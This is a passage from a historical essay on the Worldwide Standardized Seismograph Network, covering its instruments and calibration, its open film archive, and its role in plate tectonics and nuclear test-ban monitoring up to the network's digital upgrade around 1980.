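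Canada, by contrast, was absent because it was building a good network itself. The Government of Canada's *National Seismograph Network (1971)* traces the standard Canadian station back to the equipment used at Resolute, in the Arctic, during the International Geophysical Year. Like a WWSSN station, it produced six seismograms a day, but its instruments came from different makers and had different characteristics. Canada microfilmed the records and gave the American data center a master copy, from which the center sold copies to anyone. Researchers could therefore get Canadian data almost as easily as WWSSN data, though they had to correct for the different instruments before comparing the two.

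### Inside a station

A seismometer is a weight on a spring or hinge inside a frame that stands on the ground. When the ground shakes, the frame moves with it and the weight lags behind. In the WWSSN's instruments, this relative motion generated a small electric current. The current went to a galvanometer, which turned a tiny mirror by an amount that depended on the current. The mirror reflected a beam of light onto photographic paper wrapped around a slowly rotating drum. The light traced a straight line while the ground was still and a wavy one when it moved.

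Each station had six of these systems, three for short-period waves and three for long-period waves. In each set, one instrument measured vertical motion, one measured north-south motion, and one measured east-west motion. A researcher could combine the three records to work out which direction the ground had moved.

The designers used two sets of instruments because of microseisms, a constant trembling of the ground caused mainly by ocean waves. Microseisms are strongest at periods (the time one oscillation takes) of about 3 to 9 seconds. An instrument sensitive enough to show a weak P-wave at a period of one second would fill its paper with microseisms if it were equally sensitive at six seconds. The designers therefore made one set sensitive to periods below the microseism band and the other to periods above it, and accepted that neither would record signals within the band well.

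The figures below come from the National Academies and Glover, except the time covered by one line, which is calculated from the paper speed and sheet size.

| | Short-period system | Long-period system |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer | Benioff | Press-Ewing type |
| Natural period of the seismometer | 1 second | 15 or 30 seconds |
| Natural period of the galvanometer | 0.75 seconds | 100 seconds |
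| Available magnifications | 3,125 to 400,000 | 750 to 6,000 |
| Paper speed | 60 mm a minute | 15 or 30 mm a minute |
| Time covered by one line | 15 minutes | 60 or 30 minutes |
| Main use | P-waves, body-wave magnitude | Surface waves, surface-wave magnitude |

Both types of seismometer are named after members of the Berkner panel, Hugo Benioff and Frank Press. The government thus followed the panel's advice by buying designs that two panelists had developed, although these were also among the best available.

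The long-period set mattered most for a test ban because it recorded the surface waves that the Berkner panel had hoped to use for identification. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019) explains that the designers shaped the WWSSN's response to catch surface waves from very small events, so that seismologists could identify smaller earthquakes and explosions than before.

A crystal clock, accurate to one part in ten million, or about a hundredth of a second a day, controlled the speed of the drum and made regular time marks on the paper. Every twelve hours the system automatically added a radio time signal to the record, so a reader could see how far the clock had drifted. Good timing was fairly new in seismology, because crystal clocks became easy to obtain only after the Second World War. Timing errors matter because P-waves travel at roughly 8 km a second just below the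 Earth's crust, so a one-second clock error can shift a calculated location by several kilometers. The WWSSN clock was accurate enough that timing was now limited by how finely a person could read the trace. On a short-period record, one second took up one millimeter of paper.

The equipment also had to work wherever the survey sent it, so it accepted a wide range of voltages at 50 or 60 cycles a second and could run on batteries for eight hours if the power failed. It was still sensitive to its surroundings, and a users' guide to the records (USGS, 2014) illustrates several kinds of false signal on the long-period instruments. Changes in air pressure inside the vault could produce slow waves with a period of 50 seconds or more, convection currents may have produced others, and temperature changes could bend a spring or hinge and make the trace jump. An inexperienced reader might mistake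 some of these for motions of the Earth.

### How identical instruments made measurements comparable

The magnification of a seismograph is the height of the trace divided by the movement of the ground. Suppose that a short-period instrument has a magnification of 50,000 at a period of one second, a setting that the USGS guide uses as an example. If the ground moves by one micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) with that period, the trace moves by

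0.001 mm × 50,000 = 50 mm.

In the guide's example for the long-period system, the magnification is 1,500, so a ground movement of one micrometer with a period of 15 seconds gives a trace of only 1.5 mm.

The short-period trace in this example would swing 50 mm. A day's record took up 96 lines on a sheet 29 cm high, so the lines were about 3 mm apart and the swing would have crossed more than a dozen of them. During a strong earthquake the lines became a tangle. Like older instruments, these seismographs could not record weak and strong signals at the same setting. Operators chose the magnification to suit the background noise, so a quiet site in the middle of a continent could use a much higher setting than an island surrounded by surf.

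Signals from small distant explosions were much weaker. Seismologists calculate body-wave magnitude with the formula

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q,

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion in micrometers, T is its period in seconds, and Q is a correction for the distance and depth of the event. For a shallow event several thousand kilometers away, Q is a little under 7. An explosion of magnitude 4.8, like the Soviet test of October 1961, would therefore move the ground by roughly a hundredth of a micrometer. At a magnification of 50,000 this is half a millimeter on the paper, barely thicker than the line. At the highest setting of 400,000 it is about 4 mm, which a reader can measure, provided that the site is quiet enough to use that setting.

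Magnification also depends on the period of the wave. A seismometer with a natural period of one second responds strongly to waves of about that period and only weakly to much slower ones, because during a slow movement the weight has time to follow the frame. The galvanometer has its own natural period, which also affects the magnification. A graph of magnification against period is called a response curve, and converting a trace into ground motion requires the curve of the instrument that recorded it.

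Comparing records from two instruments is laborious if their response curves have different shapes. A seismic signal contains many periods. One instrument may enlarge the one-second part and shrink the three-second part, while the other does the reverse, so the same ground movement produces traces that differ in shape as well as height. Before the WWSSN, a difference between two countries' seismograms could therefore come from the Earth, the event or the equipment.

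The WWSSN largely removed the equipment from that list. A switch doubled or halved the magnification of the short-period system in steps of six decibels, without significantly changing the shape of the curve. A user could then compare ground motion at two stations, for waves of the same period, by dividing the height of each trace by the station's magnification. If a station in Bolivia runs at 100,000 and records a one-second wave 20 mm high, while a station in Finland runs at 25,000 and records the same wave 10 mm high, the ground moved 0.2 micrometers in Bolivia and 0.4 in Finland, despite the smaller Finnish trace.

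If a researcher misjudged a station's setting by one step, the calculated ground motion would be wrong by a factor of two and the magnitude by 0.3. The magnitude error was as large as the gap between the American and Soviet magnitudes for Blanca in 1959. So the network needed a way to show the true setting on the record itself.

At the beginning and end of each record, the station sent a calibration pulse, a small electric current of known strength, through the seismometer. The current pushed the weight with a known force, as a sudden movement of the ground would, and the trace made a characteristic jump. The height of the jump showed the magnification, and its shape showed whether the response curve was still correct. The National Academies note that no earlier network had widely achieved this.

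The calibration pulse was recorded on the seismogram, so a researcher in another country could measure it on a copy and check the instrument without relying on the word of the operator or the survey. The pulse may also have offered some protection against the switching of wires that had worried Western delegates in 1958, because reversing the wires between seismometer and galvanometer should also turn the pulse upside down. A technician who understood this could have reversed the calibration wires too, so the pulse exposed accidental reversals more reliably than deliberate ones.

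The instruments were not perfectly identical. The long-period seismometers came in versions with natural periods of 15 and 30 seconds. Their response curves differ, so a user had to know which version had made a record. Instruments also drifted from their design as they aged. For its guide, USGS measured about thirty calibration pulses for each long-period version and used their average to calculate a typical response curve, which it set beside the intended one. Researchers could make that correction half a century later because the pulses were on the film.

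### From the darkroom to the data center

Once a day, an operator took the exposed sheets off the drums, put on fresh paper and developed the old sheets in a darkroom. USGS's *Preserving Historic Earthquake Records and Photos of the Instruments that Recorded Them* describes this process as laborious. Each sheet measured about 29 by 91 cm. At six sheets per station per day, a network of 120 stations produced about 260,000 sheets a year.

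The standard equipment also included a contact printer, which let the operator make a full-size copy of a seismogram for the host to use while the original was away. The originals went to the survey's data center in Washington, which photographed them and returned them to the stations that owned them. The center and its cameras later moved to Asheville, North Carolina, and then to Boulder, Colorado.

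The long, narrow sheets did not suit ordinary microfilm equipment, so the survey had a special system developed. Its high-resolution cameras preserved the scale of the originals accurately, because any distortion would have spoiled measurements of time and amplitude. The system usually copied each seismogram onto its own film chip, a piece of 70 mm film about 12 cm long. IRIS's *About SPUD* (IRIS was a consortium of American universities that ran seismic data services) describes the center's chips as arranged by station and year. The center also supplied rolls of 35 mm film.

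Scanning figures in Legacy Seismic Data's *WWSSN* imply that the film chips were about one-eighth the size of the paper records. One second of a short-period record took up one millimeter on paper but only about an eighth of a millimeter on film. Users had to enlarge a chip before they could measure anything, but they could fit years of a station's records into a few drawers.

Copies were cheap because the price covered little beyond the copying. The National Academies report that the data center charged only the cost of copying for the Canadian records. The WWSSN's own records were available to anyone at a nominal price. According to Glover's catalog, in 1983 customers paid in advance, and seismologists from the United States or abroad could arrange a visit and use the collection for free. Researchers who wanted one earthquake as recorded at sixty stations could order all the copies from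 one office. Before the network existed, they would have had to ask sixty institutions to lend or copy their only originals, and any of them could have refused.

The film service was slow. Paper records had to travel from places such as Samoa, Kenya and the Antarctic to the United States for filming, and customers then had to wait for copies. Nobody could use the service to raise an alarm on the day of a test, but it suited people who wanted to re-examine an event, compare it with hundreds of others and argue about it in a journal.

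The surviving collections give some idea of who acquired the copies. Lamont has a complete set of film chips, which now includes Caltech's former collection. Northwestern University has part of a set, and the British Geological Survey has film chips and later microfiche. The Earthquake Research Institute in Tokyo has 16,100 rolls of microfilm from 167 stations, more than the WWSSN ever had, so its collection must include other networks. According to USGS (2010), a library the agency ran in California held about five million chips. These were all large institutions with room for a big archive, so we can't learn much from their collections about researchers who ordered a few dozen seismograms for a single paper. Staff and students at an institution with a full set could look up any event on any day without telling the government which one interested them.

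An American government office made and sold the copies, so the system was not wholly independent of one of the parties to the test-ban dispute. An official could in theory have removed an awkward seismogram from the collection, but this was risky because the original went back to the host, which could show it to anyone who asked. A host government could also have held back a sheet, but the gap in the series would have been visible, and stations in neighboring countries would normally have recorded the same event. These safeguards did not require the hosts or the Americans to be especially honest, because several institutions in different countries held records of the same waves.

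### The Soviet network

The Soviet Union built its own standardized network, the Unified System of Seismic Stations. It had 168 stations, more than the WWSSN, but all were in one country. Its standard Kirnos seismographs magnified the ground's motion fairly evenly over periods from a fraction of a second to ten seconds or more, so they recorded large earthquakes more accurately than either of the WWSSN's systems. They also picked up the microseisms that the American design largely cut out, so they could not run at the very high magnifications needed for weak distant signals. Because the two types of instrument emphasized different parts of the same wave, American and Soviet scientists could get different magnitudes for the same event even when both had measured it correctly.

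The greater difference was in access. Glover's catalog lists the networks whose seismograms a customer could order from the American data center in 1983. It includes 17 Chinese stations but has no entry for the Soviet network. Routine exchange with China had begun in late 1980, when the center installed a 70 mm camera at the State Seismological Bureau. A separate international scheme supplied packages of seismograms for earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 and for some unusual events, but not continuous daily records from every station.

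Foreign scientists studying Soviet explosions thus had to rely mainly on stations outside the Soviet Union. The United States, by contrast, had WWSSN stations at Goldstone, California, and Dugway, Utah, both within 500 km of the Nevada Test Site. Their seismograms went to the data center with all the others, and a Soviet seismologist could order them on the same terms as an American one.

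## What researchers found in the records, 1961 to 1973

Nuclear explosions took up very little of the film. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early test-ban talks failed, about one a week. Roughly 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur every year, about twenty a day. The records were therefore far more useful to seismologists with no interest in weapons than to those who studied only explosions, and the network's best-known results were about the movement of continents.

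In 1960, many geologists still doubted that continents move, largely because nobody had explained how they could push through the rock of the ocean floor. Harry Hess and Robert Dietz then proposed that the floor moves too. They suggested that new sea floor forms along the mid-ocean ridges, a chain of underwater mountains that runs through all the oceans, and spreads outward on both sides. Magnetic surveys by ships soon strongly supported this idea. Earthquakes on the ridges could provide a separate test if seismologists could tell which way the rock had moved several kilometers below the surface of a remote ocean.

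### How first motions show which way a fault slipped

The Geneva experts of 1958 had wanted to use first motions only for finding at least one station where the ground first moved down. With readings from many stations, a seismologist can also work out the direction of slip.

An earthquake on a vertical fault that runs east-west might jerk the northern block east and the southern block west. The northern block then pushes the rock ahead of it, to the northeast, and pulls away from the rock behind it, to the northwest. The southern block pushes toward the southwest and pulls away from the southeast. Stations to the northeast and southwest therefore record an upward first motion, and stations to the northwest and southeast record a downward one. The line of the fault and a second line at right angles to it separate the four quarters.

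The real calculation is in three dimensions, because the waves travel down into the Earth and curve back up to the stations. The seismologist imagines a small sphere around the point where the earthquake began, works out where the wave to each station left that sphere, and marks the spot with a black dot if the ground at the station first moved up or a white dot if it first moved down. The seismologist then looks for two planes at right angles that separate the black dots from the white ones.

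The tilt of the planes shows what kind of earthquake it was. If both are nearly vertical, the blocks slid past each other horizontally. When the crust is stretching, one block drops along a sloping fault, and distant stations mostly record a downward first motion. When the crust is being squeezed, one block rides up over the other, and distant stations mostly record an upward first motion. Earthquakes of this last kind complicated test-ban monitoring, because explosions also produce upward first motions, and do so at every station.

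First motions alone cannot show which of the two planes is the fault. In the example above, a north-south fault whose eastern side moved north would produce the same four quarters. To choose between the planes, researchers need other evidence, such as a map of the faults in the area.

The method is also very sensitive to wrong readings, because a single misread trace puts a black dot among the white ones. In many studies before the WWSSN, 15 to 20 percent of the readings contradicted the published solution, and seismologists who studied the same earthquake often disagreed.

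### The test on the mid-ocean ridges

The crest of a mid-ocean ridge is broken into segments that are offset sideways along fracture zones, which are long, straight belts of rough sea floor that look like great faults. Near the equator in the Atlantic, a series of these offsets carries the crest east as one goes south, by a total of nearly 35 degrees of longitude.

In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson suggested that the ridge had been stepped from the start and that new sea floor spreads from each piece of its crest. Between the ends of two neighboring pieces, the floor north of the fracture zone would then be moving east, away from the northern crest, and the floor south of it would be moving west, away from the southern crest. Wilson called this a transform fault. The more obvious explanation was that faults had cut a once continuous ridge and dragged the pieces apart. In that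 case the floor south of each fault would have moved east relative to the floor north of it.

The two explanations thus predicted slip in opposite directions on the same fault, and earthquakes in different places. If faults had displaced the ridge, earthquakes should occur along the whole length of a fracture zone. On a transform fault, they should occur almost only between the two ridge crests, because beyond the crests the seafloor on both sides of the fracture zone moves in the same direction.

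Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at the Lamont observatory, saw that he could settle the question with the new records. In *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges* (1967), he worked out the slip in 17 earthquakes that occurred between March 1962 and March 1966.

| Where the earthquakes were | Number | Type of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture zones of the mid-Atlantic ridge | 7 | Horizontal, in the direction Wilson predicted |
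| Fracture zones of the East Pacific rise | 3 | Horizontal, in the direction Wilson predicted |
| Crest of the mid-Atlantic ridge, away from known fracture zones | 2 | Stretching |
| Extensions of the ridge system into the Arctic and East Africa | 4 | Stretching |
| Macquarie ridge, south of New Zealand | 1 | Squeezing |

All ten earthquakes on fracture zones had slipped in the direction that Wilson's theory required. In each case one of the two possible fault planes lined up closely with the fracture zone, so the choice between them was easy. One of the ten, a small earthquake in the remote southeast Pacific, was weaker evidence because it had too few readings for a full solution. Sykes had to assume that it had slipped horizontally along the fracture zone before he could determine the direction.

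The other earthquakes showed that the crust at the crest was stretching, as it should be if new seafloor forms there. Sykes also used a computer to recalculate the positions of ten years of earthquakes in the equatorial Atlantic and found that nearly all the activity on each fracture zone lay between the two crests.

Fewer than 1 percent of his readings contradicted the solutions. He read every seismogram himself and used the long-period records wherever he could. At Arequipa in Peru, he could not tell which way the short-period trace had first moved in an earthquake of March 1963, but the long-period trace clearly went up. The new stations were sensitive enough for him to use earthquakes as small as magnitude 6. With the older instruments he would have needed earthquakes of about magnitude 7, which strike the ridges only once every few years, so he might have waited decades for the same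 sample.

Sykes also found some faulty stations. First motions at four of them, including Port Hardy in Canada, consistently disagreed with those at neighboring stations, as if someone had connected the wires backwards. When he asked the data center, it confirmed the fault at three of the stations, and technicians corrected it during maintenance visits. Western delegates had feared reversed wires in 1958, when they refused to rely on Soviet stations. These reversals were presumably accidents, but Sykes had caught them from New York by comparing copies of the records, without visiting any of the stations. They were easier to find because his earthquakes were large and many stations had recorded them. A reversal that affected only one small event would have been much harder to notice.

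A year later, Isacks, Oliver and Sykes wrote in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics* (1968) that this was a case in which a "yes-or-no answer could be supplied by data analysis". By then seismologists had solutions for more than fifty earthquakes on the ridge system, and the pattern had held.

The three Lamont seismologists wanted to know whether earthquakes everywhere fitted what is now called plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of a few large, rigid plates. Xavier Le Pichon had divided the surface into six plates and used magnetic and topographic data from the ridges to calculate how each must be moving. His results also implied how plates should move where they meet on the far side of an ocean, where he had no such data. Isacks and colleagues compared these predictions with the slip in about a hundred earthquakes around the world and found that they agreed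 remarkably well. This was a stronger test than fitting a theory to the earthquakes afterward, because most of the predictions came from a different kind of evidence.

They also had to explain where old sea floor goes. Earthquakes beneath the deep ocean trenches mostly showed one plate sliding under another, at estimated rates of up to 5 to 15 cm a year in the more active places. An influential 1957 study had found mainly horizontal slip there, but it relied on the poor readings of the time. In the Tonga islands, Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks had found that waves from deep earthquakes traveled faster and lost less strength along the sloping zone of earthquakes than through the rock beside it. They concluded that a slab about 100 km thick was sinking into the Earth, to a depth of almost 700 km.

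In *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics*, Isacks and colleagues acknowledged that the paper clearly favored the new theory. They searched seismology for evidence against it and reported no serious obstacle, though they listed several deep earthquakes and large faults that the theory did not yet explain. The WWSSN deserves much of the credit for this result, but not all of it. The magnetic evidence for a spreading sea floor came first and did not depend on the network, and Lamont ran its own stations in the Fiji-Tonga region.

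The new theory was useful for monitoring explosions too. The American test Long Shot, in the Aleutian Islands, had gone off above one of these sinking slabs. Waves traveled faster through the slab than in other directions, so a seismologist who assumed the same speed in every direction would get the explosion's location wrong. Isacks and colleagues expected better knowledge of such structures to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, which they called "seismology's chief problem of a political nature".

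### Fewer Soviet earthquakes to explain

The test ban depended on how many Soviet earthquakes might be mistaken for bombs. The United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious events on site, so each additional unidentified earthquake strengthened its case for more inspections. In 1960 it asked for about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

The American estimates of Soviet earthquakes were found to be based on records from just two years, 1932 and 1936. Analysts had calculated from them that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, which they then thought equivalent to a 19 or 20 kt explosion in tuff, and 600 above magnitude 4.0, or about 2 kt. With more recent and better data, Project Vela lowered the estimates to about 40 above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0.

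This first correction came from inside the government's program. Officials paid for better data, which undercut an estimate that had supported the American position, and they published the result without outside scientists forcing them to. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the figures to a congressional subcommittee in July 1962. The WWSSN can have contributed little to the correction, because most of its stations were less than a year old or not yet open, and estimating the number of earthquakes per year takes several years of records.

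Vela's data affected the negotiations almost at once. In August 1962 American and British delegates said they would accept fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had been asking for, and by the end of the year the United States was offering 8 to 10. The data now suggested only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. But Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three inspections, and the two sides settled for the limited treaty of 1963.

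In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt device, in salt in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those of a 5 kt test in Nevada, which encouraged supporters of a ban. But when seismologists calculated its position from the arrival times, they placed it about 130 km deep, though it was actually about 350 meters down. No one can drill to 130 km, so under the rules then being discussed, Gnome would have passed for an earthquake. The calculation failed because seismic waves cross the Earth's crust at different speeds in different regions. Corrections could solve the problem, but they required records of events at known locations in each region, and the West had almost none from the Soviet Union.

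Romney had thought that 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year might be mistaken for 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s that number had fallen to about zero. His estimate had been wrong at several steps. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide reached magnitude 4, nearly three times the modern number. He expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to about magnitude 4 to 4.5, while Richards and Zavales put the limit at 3 to 3.5 even for a sparser one. His formula also gave a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. Later formulas give about 4.5 for a typical test in Nevada and 5.0 for one at the main Soviet site, and far fewer earthquakes reach 5.0 than 4.4.

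### Comparing surface waves with body waves

These corrections reduced the number of doubtful earthquakes, but seismologists still needed a reliable way to identify the rest. First motions were unreliable for small events because a weak P-wave often emerges gradually from the background noise, and then no one can tell whether the trace first went up or down. Sykes avoided this problem by using earthquakes of about magnitude 6. The P-wave from a magnitude 4.5 event is roughly thirty times smaller, so the method that had worked well on the ocean ridges was of little use for identifying small explosions.

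A better method compared the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface with faster waves. An explosion is brief and compact and pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake of similar size breaks a larger area of rock over a longer time. The earthquake therefore produces much stronger surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When the faster waves were of equal size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest observed from explosions.

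Seismologists could express this with two magnitudes they already used, mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. Long Shot had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, Long Shot's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than the earthquake's would have been. Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then applied the comparison to two events in southern Algeria, where France had been testing, and correctly identified both as explosions.

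Long Shot was an unusually clear case. In Nevada, the average gap between earthquakes and explosions was 0.8 magnitude units, or a factor of about six, which is still enough to separate the two groups. The comparison was also more robust than first motion, because seismologists could average both magnitudes over many stations and did not need to see the beginning of the signal. It required calibrated short-period and long-period instruments, and every WWSSN station had both.

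With the network's records, seismologists could routinely compare Ms with mb for events around the world down to about mb 4.5. In 1983, Sykes, Jack Evernden and Inés Cifuentes reported that 90 percent of all events of mb 4.5 and above were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, and so were clearly earthquakes. Comparing Ms with mb identified all of the remaining 10 percent. The method and most of the stations had existed since the 1960s. Richards and Zavales judge that this would have been good enough to police the ban on tests above magnitude 4.75 that the two sides had discussed in 1960, although the WWSSN would have needed extra stations to detect events better in Europe and Asia. The finding applies to tests that nobody tried to hide, because a country could have brought an explosion below mb 4.5 by muffling it in a large cavity.

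These findings came too late for the negotiators of 1963, and outside scientists sometimes learned of the best results late. In 1971 two researchers at Teledyne Geotech, a contractor, found that the comparison still worked below mb 4 in Nevada. Their report came out several years later, and until then scientists who relied on the open literature had reason to think the method was weaker than it was.

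### Did open records create the community?

By the early 1970s many seismologists could study explosions and earthquakes from the same films and argue with officials about both. The history of the 1960s supports giving the open records only part of the credit, because several other things changed at the same time. Becks Bendick, who heads the consortium that helps run the WWSSN's modern successor, makes a stronger claim in the Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025), calling the WWSSN one of the purest scientific examples of "if you build it, they will come".

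Seismologists had standard instruments long before the 1960s. Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I* describes a network of about 30 nearly identical seismographs that John Milne set up around 1900. It led to one of the first catalogs of the world's earthquakes, and the stations of that era provided the evidence for the Earth's core. Yet seismology was still a small field half a century later. Milne's instruments were much cruder than the WWSSN's, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that uniform equipment alone doesn't attract a large community.

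The importance of uniform instruments also depended on what researchers were measuring. A first motion is either up or down, and reading it does not require exact magnification, so Sykes could add records from about 25 Canadian stations and about 20 that worked with Lamont, whose instruments differed from the WWSSN's. For his test, good long-period records from many places were more important than identical instruments. Uniformity mattered more for comparing Ms with mb, because that comparison depends on the size of the waves, so an error in one station's calibration directly affects the result.

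The evidence that cheap copies of seismograms mattered is stronger. In 1964 the Soviet seismologist L. A. Misharina studied 13 earthquakes on the mid-Atlantic ridge, mostly using readings from printed station bulletins rather than the original seismograms. Like Sykes, she found mainly horizontal slip, but many of her fault planes did not line up with the fracture zones and a rather high share of the readings conflicted. Sykes could check the traces himself, reject doubtful ones and identify stations with reversed wiring. Better instruments explain some of the difference, but he could not have made these checks if the records had stayed in the observatories.

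Copies of the records also let seismologists correct one another. William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger, of Saint Louis University, had tentatively concluded that squeezing caused an Atlantic earthquake of March 1962. Another seismologist, R. Stefánsson, found that a small foreshock a few seconds earlier had confused the first motions. His solution and Sykes's both showed horizontal slip and agreed to within two degrees.

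But Stauder and Bollinger's work is also the best evidence against attributing too much to the records. They used WWSSN seismograms before Sykes did and studied seven of the same earthquakes. Apart from the one with the foreshock, their fault planes agreed with his to within about 15 degrees. They apparently did not notice that every earthquake with horizontal slip lay on a fracture zone and that one of its planes ran along it. In all their examples the ridge happened to step the same way, so they could not have tested Wilson's theory fully. Sykes had examples of steps in both directions. Both groups had equal access to the records, but Sykes worked at Lamont, where colleagues studying the magnetism of the sea floor showed him their papers before publication, so he was better placed to know what to look for.

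Skill in reading seismograms also mattered. For those seven earthquakes, between 5 and 30 percent of Stauder and Bollinger's P-wave readings were inconsistent, compared with fewer than 1 percent in Sykes's whole study. This skill comes from training, which a complete set of films would have made easier, but there is little direct evidence of how many students entered the field because of the films.

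Sykes could have reached his central result without a computer, though his case would have been weaker. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York gave him computing time, which he needed to recalculate the positions of hundreds of earthquakes, some from before the network existed. He worked out the direction of slip by hand, plotting dots on a printed grid and reading the angles to within a degree or two.

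Funding is the most serious rival explanation. Federal support for seismology had multiplied before most of the stations opened, and Vela Uniform helped pay for both the 1967 and the 1968 papers. The same program bought the instruments, supported the copying of records and funded many of the people who used the copies, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the data from that of the grants. Some of the users were also not newcomers. Oliver had signed the Berkner panel's report that recommended the network, and had worked on identifying explosions before he studied sinking slabs.

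The money probably did most to enlarge the field, and the open records did most to determine what researchers could do. A researcher with a grant but no films would have depended on whatever data the observatories or a government office chose to release. The films let researchers choose their own questions and check the traces behind other people's answers. Many of them began by studying earthquakes and could later use what they had learned to judge claims about explosions, as Sykes did.

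The chance to study earthquakes also gave host countries a reason to take part. According to *seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to them as an advance in basic seismology and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. The secrecy cannot have been complete, since ARPA had publicly announced Project Vela in 1960. Still, countries that joined to study earthquakes received what they had been promised.

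Open records did not guarantee that anyone would look at them. The Soviet test of 11 October 1961, for example, was long neglected. Richards and Zavales write that six new stations recorded it, but that count is uncertain. Albuquerque, usually counted as the first station in the network, had opened only that month, and Isacks and colleagues say that the network began operating in 1962. Some of the six may have been older Coast and Geodetic Survey stations that the network later absorbed.

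Seismologists could measure the magnitude of a Soviet explosion from the films, but they could not convert it into a yield without calibration data that governments kept to themselves. Sykes joined the American team negotiating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, after more than a decade of open records. He recalls in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that just two people controlled virtually all the information on how to convert magnitude to yield for Soviet tests, and that both seemed determined to prevent a complete ban.

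## How the network lost its sponsor and was replaced, 1967 to 2026

ARPA stopped funding the WWSSN at the end of fiscal year 1967, just as the network was nearing its full size and seven years before Sykes joined the treaty negotiators in 1974. The likeliest reason is that ARPA's business was research, and keeping a finished network supplied with photographic paper was a routine job for some other agency. ARPA continued to support seismology itself. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts ARPA's funding for university seismologists at about $6 million a year until 1983, at least six times what the network had cost to run.

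The Commerce Department was supposed to take over the funding, since its Coast and Geodetic Survey already looked after the stations. But Congress deadlocked over the transfer, and the money did not come. Other agencies contributed a little, mostly to buy and ship photographic supplies. The survey suspended routine maintenance and the training of station operators.

A panel that the National Academies set up in 1976 described what followed as a near failure. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research, rescued the foreign stations with grants of $283,500 a year. The Commerce Department gave comparable support to 31 stations run by American agencies, and local institutions helped pay for some of the others in the United States. In 1973 the US Geological Survey (USGS) took over the foreign stations and data quality checks, while NOAA, the Commerce Department's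 new ocean and weather agency, continued to copy and sell records. USGS received the NSF grant without any increase and had to pass $99,400 of it to NOAA for the data center.

USGS then failed twice to get a proper budget for the network. The Department of the Interior, its parent, struck the item from the request for fiscal year 1976. A year later the department gave it high priority, but the White House budget office struck it. By then three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for maintenance or calibration, and the quality of the records was starting to suffer.

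The network kept running mostly because its hosts wanted the seismograms for their own work. The calibration pulses on the films still showed users how far a neglected instrument had drifted.

The panel wanted at least $860,000 a year for the WWSSN. In *Support for the Improved Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, it also estimated that running the old stations together with several newer networks would cost $1.89 million a year. Under this larger plan, four traveling technicians would visit every station once in two years. The panel noted that at least 14 federal agencies depended on seismological information. This probably made funding harder to secure, since each agency had little reason to pay for all the others. Sales of the cheap film copies could not have kept the network going either. USGS ran the WWSSN on reduced support until 1996 and then closed it.

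### Why film could not hold weak and strong signals together

By the 1970s the network also had a technical problem that money for maintenance would not have solved. The dynamic range of a recorder is the ratio between the largest and smallest signals it can record at one setting. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(largest ÷ smallest).

On a WWSSN sheet, the smallest readable movement was about half a millimeter, and the largest possible swing was the height of the sheet, 290 mm. The ratio of about 580, or 55 decibels, overstates the usable range because large swings overlapped the neighboring lines.

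The Soviet test of October 1961 left a 4 mm trace. At the same magnification, ground motion a thousand times stronger, which a great earthquake can easily cause, would have needed 4 meters of paper. If an operator had turned the magnification down far enough to keep the earthquake on the sheet, the explosion's trace would have been too small to see.

A digital recorder measures the voltage from the seismometer many times a second and stores each measurement as a whole number. With 16 binary digits, or bits, it can distinguish 65,536 levels, a range of about 96 decibels. With 24 bits it can distinguish almost 17 million levels, a range of about 144 decibels, although electronic noise reduces the usable range.

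The extra range also removed the main reason for having separate short-period and long-period instruments. A recorder with enough range can store the whole signal, including the microseisms that the WWSSN's instruments had to suppress. A researcher can then filter them out on a computer, and try a different filter if the first one removes too much. To do this with WWSSN records, researchers first had to trace the lines by hand, which the National Academies panel called slow and not very accurate.

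The panel therefore proposed converting 50 WWSSN stations to digital recording, at a cost of $1.45 million. In *Test and calibration of the Digital World-Wide Standardized Seismograph* (1982), Peterson and Hutt describe a smaller program, with 19 stations planned. ARPA, which had dropped the network a decade earlier, paid for 15 recorders. USGS and other organizations bought a few more, including one that the University of Bergen in Norway installed itself. Technicians began the installations in 1980, but progress was slow, and Peterson and Hutt could not give a completion date because funding was uncertain. A later count gives only 13 upgraded stations.

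The new recorders used the old seismometers with special amplifiers. They stored long-period signals continuously. They also recorded an intermediate band, which covered some of the gap between the two sets of paper records. To save tape, they kept intermediate and short-period signals only when triggered, so a very weak P-wave could leave no digital record.

The designers also had to choose how to use the 16 bits. Some recorders of the time used a few bits to change the scale, which let them cover a wider range but measured large signals in coarser steps. Peterson and Hutt's group chose fixed steps for their better resolution, which is useful when a small signal arrives during a large one, as it would if a country tried to hide a test in an earthquake.

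### The universities' network

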